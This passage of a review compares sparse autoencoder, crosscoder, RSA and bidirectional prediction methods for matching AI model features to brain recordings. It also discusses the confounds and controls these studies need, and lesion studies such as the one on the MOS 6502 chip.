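An earlier study had already characterised the first voxels examined. Some responded to hard sentences, and surprisal alone predicted their responses as well as any set of features. Others responded to abstract meanings. A feature for emotions and relationships raised the predicted response in 144 of 160 such voxels, and a feature for places and scenery lowered it in 156. Recovering these known preferences supports the method, since the SAE was trained without brain data.

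The feature list for any one voxel is much less reliable. When Lepori and colleagues split the sentences into two halves and repeated the selection on each, the two lists for an abstract voxel shared an average of 24% of all the features on either list. Two lists of 18 with that overlap would share about seven features. The results across the groups of voxels were more consistent, with 11 of the top 15 features appearing in both halves. The claim that abstract voxels tend to respond to emotional language is therefore better supported than a list of 18 features for one voxel.

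Two of the most widely selected features, which activate on the first token of a sentence, also can't mean the same thing in the brain as they do in Gemma. If such a feature has a strength of 60 on the first token and 0 elsewhere, averaging gives 10 for a six-token sentence and 6 for a ten-token one, so the average depends on the number of tokens. Because the sentences all had the same number of words, a high token count meant that Gemma had split some rare words into pieces. Listeners don't hear tokens, so the voxels probably respond to something like word rarity, and the feature predicts their responses only because of the averaging.

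### Voxels that respond to people

Lepori and colleagues called voxels "ghost" voxels if they responded reliably but fitted neither the difficulty pattern nor the abstract–concrete one. They took 20 from each person and tested, for every pair, whether the features chosen for one voxel could predict the other's responses with their weights pointing in the same direction. A cluster of 32 voxels stood out. Its ten main features included relationships and emotions, descriptions of people doing things, and possessive pronouns.

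The researchers then tested these ten features on 1,490 more ghost voxels from anywhere in the left hemisphere, and the features predicted 275 of them well. A voxel counted as a match if it used at least seven of the ten features in the original direction. The five people with more than a few matches had 178 between them, and 143 of these (80%) were in the left temporoparietal junction, an area involved in thinking about other people's minds. Of the 86 well-predicted voxels that did not match, only 20 (23%) were there.

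This is good evidence that the cluster is real, because location played no part in choosing the voxels. But the pattern was not clear in three of the eight people. The area's borders also came from other people's scans, so Lepori and colleagues do not claim that the voxels belong to each participant's own "theory of mind" region. An obvious follow-up is to write new sentences about people and scan the same participants again, as Antonello and colleagues did with their stories.

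### Why general features predicted best

Across the brain's language network, the regressions used 828 features at least once but relied most on the first Matryoshka group. These 128 features make up 0.4% of the total, yet a regression restricted to them predicted brain responses better than one that could use any of the others. The group also predicted best in a separate dataset of people listening to nine stories. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the language network aligns with the model's most general information rather than its many fine distinctions.

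They caution that general features may predict best simply because voxels are a coarse measure. If a voxel contained separate neurons for weddings, arguments and job interviews, its total response might look like a preference for people. They reply that coarse features could still have been irrelevant to the brain. That is true, but it supports a conclusion about voxels and leaves open what the neurons inside them prefer.

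The small number of sentences may also have favoured the general features. A regression with more than 30,000 candidate features will find many that fit 160 training sentences by chance, and these make its predictions for new sentences worse. The risk is lower with 128 candidates. Lepori and colleagues did check that the later groups weren't inactive, and found that each of the five groups had between 37 and 51 features that were active in at least 50 sentences. A fairer comparison would draw 128 features from every group, matched for how often they are active.

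Coarse measurement could also explain why two studies disagree about whether the same features predict different brain regions. Lepori and colleagues found that features chosen for a voxel in one language region predicted voxels in other regions almost as well as voxels in the same one (0.50, compared with 0.51). *Back to the Feature* (2026) used recordings from electrodes inside the skull while people listened to a story, and found that different subsets of SAE features predicted different regions. Electrodes pick up faster and more local signals than fMRI, so both results could be right.

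An SAE might also discard information the brain uses. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, tested this by predicting fMRI responses from the part of the activations that their SAEs failed to reconstruct. The correlation was only 0.031, compared with 0.285 for the features that GPT-4 classified as about meaning.

### One feature for each voxel

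In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the layers of six image models. Without regression, they matched each voxel in people's visual cortex to the single feature whose responses were most similar to its own. They standardised both sets of responses first, so their similarity score is a correlation. They also used the features' values before ReLU, so a feature could match a voxel's low responses as well as its high ones.

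The highest correlation for any voxel was 0.76, which Mao and colleagues present as strong correspondence. The average across voxels and the eight participants was only 0.24, and a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variance. Chance can't explain the average, because with about 9,000 images, the best of a million unrelated features would reach only about 0.05. Scanner noise must lower these correlations somewhat, since they aren't corrected for the noise ceiling.

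The matches made sense at the level of brain regions. Features matched to a face area responded to faces, and those matched to a food area responded to food. But a feature that shares 6% of a voxel's variance is a poor description of that voxel. Lepori and colleagues' 18 features per voxel are harder to interpret but probably describe each voxel more accurately.

### Starting from the brain

Training the SAE on brain data removes the need for a language or image model to supply the features. *BrainExplore* does this with voxel responses, most of which were predicted rather than measured. *Beyond Black Boxes* starts from POYO+, a transformer that other researchers had trained to work out what 256 mice were seeing and doing from calcium imaging of their visual cortex.

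In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman and colleagues trained an SAE to rewrite 64 numbers from near the end of POYO+ as 192 features. In the version that reconstructed the numbers best, no more than 20 features were active at once. The researchers tested the SAE on recordings made while the mice watched stripes drift in one of eight directions at one of five rates. POYO+ identified the direction and the rate with about 45% accuracy each, compared with 12.5% and 20% for guessing. When they passed POYO+'s activity through the SAE, accuracy stayed above 40%.

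The SAE features were also more selective than the original 64 numbers. Of the 40 combinations of direction and rate, the median SAE feature responded to 16 (40%), while the median original number responded to 36 (90%). Switching off the features associated with a property made POYO+ worse at decoding that property.

These features are part of the decoder and may not correspond to anything in the mouse. The researchers mapped each feature's selectivity using the directions and rates that POYO+ decoded, not the ones on the screen. A sharply tuned feature could therefore reflect POYO+'s training to tell eight directions apart. Switching the feature off can show whether POYO+ uses it, but doesn't change the mouse's brain. To attribute the tuning to the cortex, a researcher would have to trace the feature back to particular neurons and test how they respond to the stripes on the screen.

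To find out whether a genuine brain feature is common to brain and model, the researcher still has to show an image model the same stimuli and look for a model feature that behaves the same way.

### One code for both systems

A crosscoder builds the comparison into its training. Interpretability researchers developed crosscoders to compare language models with one another. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), for instance, uses them to compare one model at different stages of training. Each source has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them share one list of feature strengths. For a language model and a brain, training would minimise

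L = mean over stimuli of [ ‖m − m̂‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖) ]

where z = ReLU(Pm + Qb + c), m̂ = Σᵢ zᵢuᵢ and b̂ = Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ

Here m lists the model's activations for a stimulus, and b lists the voxel responses to the same stimulus. The encoders P and Q, with the constants c, turn m and b into the shared feature strengths z. Feature i has a direction uᵢ in the model and a direction vᵢ in the brain. The penalty rises with the lengths of both directions, so a feature keeps a direction in a system only if it helps reconstruct that system's responses.

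The lengths offer a simple way to label each feature:

ρᵢ = ‖vᵢ‖ ÷ (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

A ratio near 1 suggests that a feature is specific to the brain, a ratio near 0 that it is specific to the model, and a ratio near 0.5 that the two share it. The researcher chooses the cut-offs. According to *Crosscoding Through Time*, Lindsey and colleagues proposed a similar ratio in 2024.

Noise can distort these labels. Suppose a model unit and a voxel both respond only to food, the researcher has scaled their responses to have the same variance, and the voxel's noise ceiling is 0.5. The food feature then has a length of 1 in the model but only 0.5 in the brain. Its ρ is 0.33, which leans towards model-specific even though food drives all of the voxel's response to the stimuli.

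The sparsity penalty makes this worse. If a feature's strength is always 1 when it is active, and no other feature interferes, the penalty shortens each of its directions by λ/2. With λ set to 1, the food feature's length falls to 0.5 in the model and to 0 in the brain, so it is labelled fully model-specific. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces misattributed concepts to this type of penalty in comparisons between a language model and its fine-tuned version. Anthropic proposes designating some features as shared and penalising them less, and found that this made the remaining model-specific features easier to interpret.

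### Family, action and colloquial speech

*Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* (2026) applies the method to language models and fMRI data from people listening to natural speech. It labels each feature by how much it contributes to predicting each system. One way to measure this contribution is to remove the feature and see how much the explained variance drops in the brain and in the model. Dividing the brain's drop by the share of brain variance that comes from the stimulus would correct the food example. That share is 0.25, so a drop of 0.25 in the brain would count as 1, the same as in the model.

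Language about the body, family and action tended to be brain-specific, while colloquial expressions tended to be specific to the language model. A brain-specific feature did more to predict brain activity than to predict the model activations in the comparison, but the model may still represent such information. Gemma's feature for emotions and relationships helped to predict Lepori and colleagues' people-related voxels, so language models carry at least some information closely related to family.

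Part of the result for colloquial expressions could be due to fMRI being too slow to separate a brief phrase such as "you know" from the words around it. Electrode recordings would test this explanation directly.

Shared labels need checking too, because a crosscoder can combine two different preferences into one feature if they happen to occur together. Suppose a storyteller raises their voice whenever they swear. A voxel responds to the raised voice, and the language model, which receives only a transcript, responds to the swear words. One feature can then reconstruct both responses. The sparsity penalty is no larger than it would be for two separate features, and the second feature can represent something else. The combined feature gets the label "shared", although the two systems respond to different things. A calmly spoken swear word would reveal the mistake because the model would respond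 to it and the voxel would not.

Some brain-specific features may have nothing to do with language. The crosscoder has to reconstruct the voxel responses it receives as input, so it can reduce its error by learning any pattern that many voxels share, including the effects of breathing or head movement. To check for this, researchers could play the same story twice, calculate the feature strengths from the first scan, and use them to predict the second. A feature that reflects a head movement should not help predict the second scan.

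### Do the features depend on the dictionary?

All these methods need a dictionary of features, and a different dictionary could change the comparison. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define *canonical* units as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They found that SAE features are incomplete and can be broken down further, and they doubt that any one size of SAE would give a unique set.

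To test completeness, they moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but an SAE with 768 features had nothing like it. They also ran this kind of test on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the model that Lepori and colleagues used.

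A second SAE was trained on the decoder directions of the first to see whether features could be broken down. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. The parts accounted for about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdown is informative but far from complete.

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain the merging. A small SAE might have three features for colours and three for shapes. A large one might instead have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because it can then represent each object with one active feature rather than two.

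Suppose a brain area represents only colour, while a model represents both colour and shape. With the small dictionary, three of the six features help to predict the brain area's activity, so half are shared. With the large dictionary, all nine features indicate the object's colour, so all of them help. The share of common features rises from 50% to 100%, although neither the brain nor the model has changed.

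All of the designs face this objection, but it affects some conclusions more than others. Prediction accuracy may barely change from one dictionary to another, since "blue" and the three blue shapes predict a blue-preferring voxel equally well. The number of features per voxel, their names and the share that two systems have in common depend much more on the dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE helps by providing several levels of detail at once, though its groups are still one choice among many. Guo and colleagues repeated their analysis with dictionaries of 8,000 to 32,000 features, a check that crosscoder studies need at least as much.

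### What a model's features can't show

A language model's features can describe a voxel only in terms of what the model represents. If a voxel responds to a raised voice, a regression on a text model's features may select a feature for swearing instead, and it could predict the voxel's responses fairly well even though the description is wrong.

Most of Lepori and colleagues' ghost voxels responded consistently to the same sentences, yet even the best sets of features had an average accuracy of only about 0.1 after correction for noise. These voxels respond to something in the sentences that the regressions did not capture. The method can locate such voxels but can't identify what they respond to.

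| Design | If the dictionary changes | Content that only the brain represents |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the brain from model features | Accuracy may hold, but feature lists and counts may not | Can find voxels it fails to predict, but can't describe what drives them |
| SAE trained on brain recordings | Features may split or merge | Can find it, if the measured responses are reliable |
| SAE inside a model of a brain | Features may split or merge | Can find only what the model learned from the recordings |
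| Crosscoder | "Shared" and "specific" labels may change too | Can find it, but has to separate it from noise |

*BrainExplore* falls between two rows of the table because its predicted responses can contain only what the encoding model learned to extract from the pictures.

A researcher could combine the designs by first fitting a model's features to the brain responses and then training an SAE on the repeatable part of the responses that those features don't explain. This SAE's features would be the best candidates for content that the model lacks. The main obstacle is a lack of data. Lepori and colleagues' 200 sentences were enough to choose among existing features but are far too few to learn new ones, and even *BrainExplore*, which had many more measured responses, needed predicted responses to find most of its concepts.

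## Judging whether the same description means the same representation

A feature of brain activity and a feature of an image classifier could both get the label "animal", and both labels could predict responses to new pictures, yet the two features could still respond differently to many pictures. A crosscoder might represent them as one shared feature, but that result depends partly on its dictionary. A researcher can also compare the two systems without labels or a dictionary, by checking whether stimuli that evoke similar responses in one system also do so in the other, or by measuring how well each system's responses predict the other's.

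### Comparing which stimuli are alike

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher first presents a set of stimuli and calculates, within each system separately, how different the response patterns are for every pair of stimuli. A common measure is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two patterns across units. The table gives invented values for three pictures.

| Pair | Brain area | Model layer |
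|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Dog and car | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns, here 0.89. The researcher doesn't have to match voxels to model units, so the two systems can have different numbers of units. Three pairs are too few for the score to mean much, but 100 pictures would give 4,950 pairs.

A high score doesn't show why the stimuli are similar. The brain area might group cats with dogs because both are animals, while the model groups them because both are furry. These three pictures can't distinguish the two explanations, but adding pictures of a goldfish and a fur coat could. The score also summarises all the units, so it can be high even if the two "animal" features match badly.

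### Predicting in both directions

*Forward prediction* uses an encoding model to predict brain responses from the AI model's activations. *Reverse prediction* uses recorded brain responses to predict the activation of each unit in the AI model.

Suppose a brain area represents only whether a picture shows an animal. A model layer has one unit for animals and three others for texture, lighting and background, and all four properties vary independently. The layer predicts the brain area perfectly. The brain area predicts the animal unit perfectly but the other three not at all, so its average score across the four units is 25%. A researcher who tested only how well the layer predicts the brain area would miss that three of the layer's four units represent properties the brain area does not.

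Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, combine the two scores with an index introduced by Muzellec and Kar:

B = 2FR ÷ (F + R)

F and R are the percentages of variance explained in the forward and reverse directions. In the example, B is 40%, much closer to the lower score than to the higher one.

Forward prediction can also succeed without a match between individual units, because a regression can combine units that don't prefer faces to predict a response that does. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) tested this for human brain regions that prefer faces, bodies or places. Model units with the same preferences lacked the stable response profiles of those regions and were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the regions'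 responses. A high forward score for a face area is therefore poor evidence that the model's "face units" correspond to it.

Reverse prediction, by contrast, misses features that the brain represents but the model does not. If the brain area in the example also represented where the animal was looking, the reverse score would stay at 25%, because the model has no unit for that. The score also depends on which neurons the researchers recorded. A model unit may be unpredictable because the brain lacks its feature or because the researchers did not record the neurons that carry it.

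### Dimensions that many networks share

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representations. They speculated that the brain's visual representations converge on these too. Mineault (2026) writes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that if the hypothesis were exactly true, neuroscientists could just wait for AI models to improve, since the models would converge on the brain. Two units with the same description would also be much more likely to represent the same thing.

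Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared stimuli on which models agree with stimuli on which they differ. Later work cites the study as evidence that what models have in common matches the human visual cortex better than what is specific to one model.

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined the shared part directly. They broke the activations of dozens of image networks into more than 200,000 principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ranked by how much variance they account for. Some networks differed only in their random starting weights, while others differed in architecture or training task.

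Each dimension got two scores. Its *universality* was the median correlation between its actual values and those predicted from other networks. Its *brain similarity*, a form of reverse prediction, was the average correlation between its actual values and those predicted from fMRI responses to 872 photographs that all eight participants had seen.

Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, so neither the other networks nor the brain could predict them. A small group scored high on both. In the three sets of trained networks, the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.61 to 0.68. High-variance dimensions tend to be more universal, which explained part of the relationship, but the correlations were still 0.29 to 0.40 after Chen and Bonner controlled for variance rank.

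They then repeated the RSA comparison with visual cortex using only each network's ten most universal dimensions, and then only five. The scores barely changed and on average rose slightly. In a late layer, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs by content, such as food, sports and animals. Similarities between photographs along these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with similarities between their captions, compared with zero for the 100 least universal dimensions.

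Agreement between networks is not enough to show that the brain represents the same thing. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, such as broad gradients of brightness, but brain responses predicted these much less well. Chen and Bonner note that networks trained to count red pixels would also share a dimension that had little to do with the brain. The trained networks they studied were all conventional vision models that had learned from natural images, so "universal" means common among models of that kind.

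A larger comparison supports the main finding. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) described each of 162 vision models with 50 dimensions, based on which of 22,248 object images the model represented as similar. They split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a more model-specific half. The more universal half better predicted recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. It also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (42% against 37%, with 33% expected by chance).

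The universal dimensions were also easier to describe. Raters found no clear visual or semantic theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. This is encouraging for a shared vocabulary, because the features most likely to be shared by several systems are also the ones people can name. But convergence was far from complete. The highest universality score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84.

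### Where models and brains part ways

Mineault treats convergence as the default and collects evidence of where it fails. Artificial networks explain only about half the variance in IT neurons' responses, and that share has stayed about the same for ten years.

Making models more accurate hasn't removed their mismatch with primates. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found on three benchmarks that alignment with primates levels off, and sometimes falls, as models approach or pass human accuracy. Mineault puts the turning point at about 70% accuracy on a standard image-classification test. He also cites Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), who found that more training data kept improving the match with human behaviour but not with neurons. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the newer models may rely on visual strategies that primates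 don't use.

Muzellec and Kar (2026) looked for such differences with reverse prediction, which uses recorded neurons to predict a model's features. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes their stimuli as 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against varied backgrounds, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other stylised versions. The models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' features less well. The model features that aligned with the brain also predicted human behaviour better.

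Muzellec and Kar found no such gap when they used neurons in one animal's brain to predict those in another's. This is a good answer to the objection that they recorded too few neurons to predict a whole model layer. The recordings might still have missed features that other visual areas represent, so a model unit that IT neurons can't predict may have a match elsewhere in the brain.

Mineault suggests the unpredictable units may carry brittle features, which help a network classify its training images but don't generalise. As support, Mineault cites Muzellec and Kar's finding that networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image had higher reverse scores.

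Kostousov and colleagues showed that training without any brain data can change the reverse score considerably. They trained a ResNet-50 on unlabelled photographs and added a penalty that controlled how quickly variance falls from one principal component to the next. If the variance of component i is proportional to 1/i^α, a larger α concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions. They tested the networks on responses from 168 sites in macaque IT cortex to 3,200 images. The reverse score rose from 12% without the penalty to 29% at the highest values of α, and the combined index B rose from about 20% to 31%.

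These networks probably did not become more like a brain. The formula for B implies that forward prediction fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Rounding makes the first figure uncertain, but the loss looks larger than the "modest" one Kostousov and colleagues describe. The best reverse scores also came from networks with α between 1.2 and 1.6, whereas reported values for visual cortex are close to 1.

A network with fewer dimensions is easier to predict from almost anything. For example, a layer whose units all measured brightness would get a high reverse score from any brain area that responds to brightness, but it would be a poor model of vision. To check whether fewer dimensions explain a better score, researchers could predict the altered network from an unrelated network as well as from the brain. If both predictions improved equally, the gain would not be specific to the brain.

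### How a small common core can hide many differences

Chen and Bonner needed only five dimensions to match the brain, while Muzellec and Kar found many model features that brain activity couldn't predict. Mineault argues that both results can be true because the methods weight dimensions differently.

Suppose a network has 205 independent dimensions, each with its own unit. Five of them also exist in the brain, and each has a variance of 16. The other 200 exist only in the network, and each has a variance of 0.1. The shared dimensions make up 2.4% of the network's dimensions but account for 80% of its variance.

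| Comparison with a brain that has only the five shared dimensions | Score |
|---|---|
| RSA | 0.999 |
| Forward prediction | 100% |
| Reverse prediction, averaged over units | 2.4% |

The RSA score assumes normally distributed values and uses squared distances between response patterns. It is high because two pictures differ mostly along the high-variance dimensions, and squaring the differences makes those dimensions count even more. Reverse prediction gives each unit the same weight, however little it varies. The average reverse score therefore also depends on how a network spreads its features over units, and it would be much higher if the network mixed all 205 dimensions in every unit.

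Small variance can't be the whole explanation, though. In the study of 162 models, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much less accurately the remaining dimensions described the model's own similarity structure. Universal dimensions mattered barely more than model-specific ones, so some of what models don't share is a substantial part of how they represent objects. This is compatible with Chen and Bonner's result, because they measured similarity to the brain, and a dimension can be important to a model without improving that match.

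Whether a labeled feature has a counterpart in the brain therefore depends on which dimension the label belongs to. An "animal" feature in the common core may well have one, but a feature for some fine texture might not, even in a model with an excellent RSA score.

### An "animal" dimension that includes cages

Even a well-matched dimension can cover different things in the two systems. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) derived dimensions from people and from an image classifier in the same way and compared them one by one in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*.

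The human data were 4.7 million choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. For each choice, a person saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. The researchers simulated the same task for VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. They compared its activations for three images, found the most similar pair, and counted the remaining image as the odd one out. They repeated this for 20 million sets of three, drawn from 24,102 images of the same objects.

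They then fitted a small set of dimensions to each set of choices. Every object got a value of zero or more on each dimension, and most values were close to zero. People's choices required 68 dimensions and the model's 70. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55, which by itself suggests a moderate match.

Two experts judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, mainly semantic or a mixture, without knowing which dimensions came from people. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, such as being an animal or a kind of food. Far more of the model's dimensions were mixed or visual, such as being round or green. Four other networks also leaned towards visual dimensions, though the tendency was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from images paired with text.

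The researchers then paired each human dimension with the model dimension that correlated best with it. The correlations reached 0.80 for the best pairs and fell gradually from there. For three strongly correlated pairs, they looked at the images on which people and the model disagreed most. In one pair, the human dimension had high values for animals, but the model's dimension had very low values for some of those animals and high values for some things that aren't animals, such as cages and wire mesh. In another pair, which concerned string-like objects, the model's dimension also included things that aren't like string.

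Cages often appear in photographs with animals, so a classifier could plausibly learn to treat them alike. A researcher who saw only the top images could reasonably label both dimensions "animal". The usual interpretability checks didn't expose the problem either. Heat maps showed the model's dimensions responding to sensible parts of each image, and images generated to maximise a dimension fitted its label. The researchers found the difference only when they looked for images with a high value in one system and a low value in the other.

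The human dimensions in this comparison come from deliberate judgements, and people who compare a dog with a lamp know what both objects are for. Neurons in visual cortex might depend more on visual properties than these judgements do, which would make them closer to the classifier. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether human object recognition has a visual bias of its own. Their results show that the classifier differs from human judgement, but they can't show that it differs as much from IT cortex.

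Similar choices were also weak evidence of similar dimensions. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the model picked the same odd one out even though different dimensions determined their choices.

### When language scores have another cause

Comparisons between language models and brains rely heavily on forward prediction, and some of their scores have had causes unrelated to how either system represents language. One cause is how researchers divide their data. An fMRI signal changes slowly, so two scans taken two seconds apart look alike whatever the person is hearing. If a researcher randomly assigns scans to training and test sets, a test scan from 5:02 may have neighbours from 5:00 and 5:04 in the training set. Any feature that also changes slowly can then predict the test scan from its neighbours, even if it contains no information about language.

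Feghhi and colleagues (2024) found that, with shuffled data, a feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain responses better than language models did. Hadidi and colleagues (2025) add that simple properties, such as word rate (how fast someone is speaking) and position in the text, can account for how well untrained language models predict brain responses.

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, offers evidence on the other side. Parra used fMRI data from six people reading 243 sentences to compare 19 language models with three models of the same general transformer design trained on protein sequences. The protein models did not align with the brain data, so the transformer design alone doesn't produce the alignment. The main result also held when Parra reduced the brain data from about 200,000 numbers per sentence to 50.

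This control rules out less than the paper's title implies. A model trained on proteins has probably learned nothing useful about English words, so the difference can't show whether the alignment comes from word meanings, grammar or something simpler. Parra also found that removing information about word order from the language models lowered their scores by up to 0.4. Sentence structure may therefore matter to the match, but Hadidi and colleagues' results suggest that simple position effects could explain part of the drop.

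The most careful test of what the scores mean is *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used fMRI data from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. To avoid the shuffling problem, they trained each encoding model on eight of the nine scanning runs and tested it on the ninth.

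Activations from BERT models significantly predicted responses across much of the brain in all three languages, and the predicted regions overlapped substantially. The match itself is therefore robust, but the usual explanations for it did poorly:

- If a model's layers mirrored successive stages of the brain, later layers should predict higher regions better. Most pairs of layers showed no significant difference in most regions, even though the activations changed steadily from layer to layer.
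- If the match came from the way models combine words in context, contextual activations should clearly outperform fixed word vectors. They didn't do so consistently, though they explained some variance of their own.
- If prediction or compression of information drove the match, the scores should follow measures of these across layers. Neither measure reproduced the pattern.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect information about words that persists from layer to layer. One result suggests that something simpler, possibly speech rate, also contributes. The highest scores were in primary auditory cortex, an early stage of hearing, although the models received only text. The researchers timed the models' features by when each word was spoken, so the features could carry information about speech rate. A predictor that contained only the word timings would show how much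 of the score timing alone explains.

The negative results also have limits. The BERT models received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, which may be too little context to give contextual activations much of an advantage. Averaging the signal over 416 regions could also hide differences between layers within a region. In an extra test in English, the larger model Mistral showed clearer differences between layers, but only in some regions and without a steady progression.

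A good prediction score from a contextual model is not enough to support a description such as "this region integrates context." If fixed word vectors predict the region's activity as accurately, "responds to certain kinds of words" fits the data just as well.

### Using another brain as the standard

Even after correction for noise, no brain would match another perfectly, so it is fairer to compare a model's score with how well two brains match under the same procedure than with a perfect score. A one-to-one match between units is so strict that two animals of the same species can fail it, while a very flexible mapping can make almost any model fit. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* therefore aligns models to brains with the same mappings that align brains to each other.

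Reaching the brain-to-brain score still doesn't prove a match. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested 47 image and video models on fMRI responses from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. With forward prediction, the best models equalled or exceeded the brain-to-brain scores in almost every visual region. Several models with very different designs and training had scores statistically indistinguishable from the top model's.

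Höfling and colleagues then compared each region's similarities to all the others. Suppose V1 in one person has a similarity of 0.6 to V1 in another person, 0.5 to the neighbouring area V2 and 0.1 to a face area. A model layer might also score 0.6 for V1, but 0.3 for V2 and 0.4 for the face area. The layer ties with the human V1 on the usual test, which compares only the V1 scores, but the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.37. In the real data, these patterns were very stable from person to person, yet even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

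The table lists the controls that a claimed match should pass, using the two "animal" features as the example.

| What else could produce the match | Control |
|---|---|
| The features overlap only on typical animals | Compare responses to fish, fur coats and empty cages, and show the images on which the systems disagree most |
| A regression built the feature from unrelated model units | Test the "animal" unit itself as well as the whole layer |
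| The model contains the brain's features and many others | Report forward and reverse prediction separately |
| The researchers recorded too few neurons, or the mapping is too flexible | Run the same test between two brains, with similar numbers of units |
| The model has so few dimensions that anything predicts it | Predict the model from an unrelated network too |
| Image statistics or network design produce the similarity | Repeat the test with an untrained network |
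| Simple properties of the stimulus drive both systems | Add brightness and size for images, or word rate, sentence length and position for language, and report what the model explains beyond them |
| Neighbouring scans leak between training and test data | Hold out whole runs or stories |
| The feature resembles many brain regions equally | Compare its pattern of scores across regions with the pattern from another person's brain |

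## Moving from response descriptions to mechanisms

Suppose a face-recognition network has three units that respond strongly to faces and to nothing else. A *detector* computes whether a face is present from the outputs of earlier units. A *relay* passes the detector's output to the stage that identifies the person. A *spur* also receives the detector's output, but no later unit receives input from it. "Responds to faces" is true of all three, and we couldn't distinguish them using any set of pictures because their responses never differ.

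Switching off each unit in turn would distinguish the detector, the relay and the spur. If the detector is off, the other two stop responding. If the relay is off, the detector still responds to faces, but the network can't name anyone. Switching off the spur changes nothing else. These differences are part of the mechanism, and a description of what each unit responds to leaves them out.

### Donkey Kong transistors

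Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand. The 6502 ran the Apple I computer, and an almost identical chip ran Atari's games console. They recorded all 3,510 transistors in a simulation of the 6502 while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

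Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned, and some of the curves had a single clear peak. Yet none of the five transistors they show has a direct role in setting pixel brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflected differences between stages of a game. If the screen is mostly dark while a game loads, any transistor that switches on often during loading will seem tuned to dark pixels.

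Next they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 had no effect. The other 385 were necessary for some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that only some games need in order to start, so it would be misleading to call the ones that only Donkey Kong needs "Donkey Kong transistors". Testing a fourth game would probably give a different list. The transistors whose removal had no effect may also do something useful that starting a game doesn't require.

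More complete data didn't solve the problem. When the researchers broke down the activity of all the transistors into six components, some followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them revealed little about how the chip carries out an instruction. A complete wiring diagram made the simulation possible, but an algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type.

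A neuroscientist could fairly object that starting up a video game is a poor experiment. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and they advise caution in generalising from chips to brains. But the chip is in many ways easier to study than a brain, since it is smaller and always behaves the same way. The study is good evidence that recording everything and disabling every part aren't enough by themselves, though it doesn't show that better-designed experiments would fail.

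### What a researcher can change

An artificial network gives a researcher nearly the same access as the simulated chip. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes *activation patching*, a method that uses this access. Given "The keys on the cabinet", a language model should continue with "are". The researcher runs the model on "The key on the cabinet", saves its activations, and then runs the plural version again with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", that component carries information about whether the subject is plural, and the model uses it.

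Repeating this for many components identifies a *circuit*, the smallest part of the network that can still do the task when everything outside it receives the wrong activations. Circuits usually make up no more than 5% of a model. Disabling a unit can show that it is necessary for the task, but a circuit must also be sufficient to do the task.

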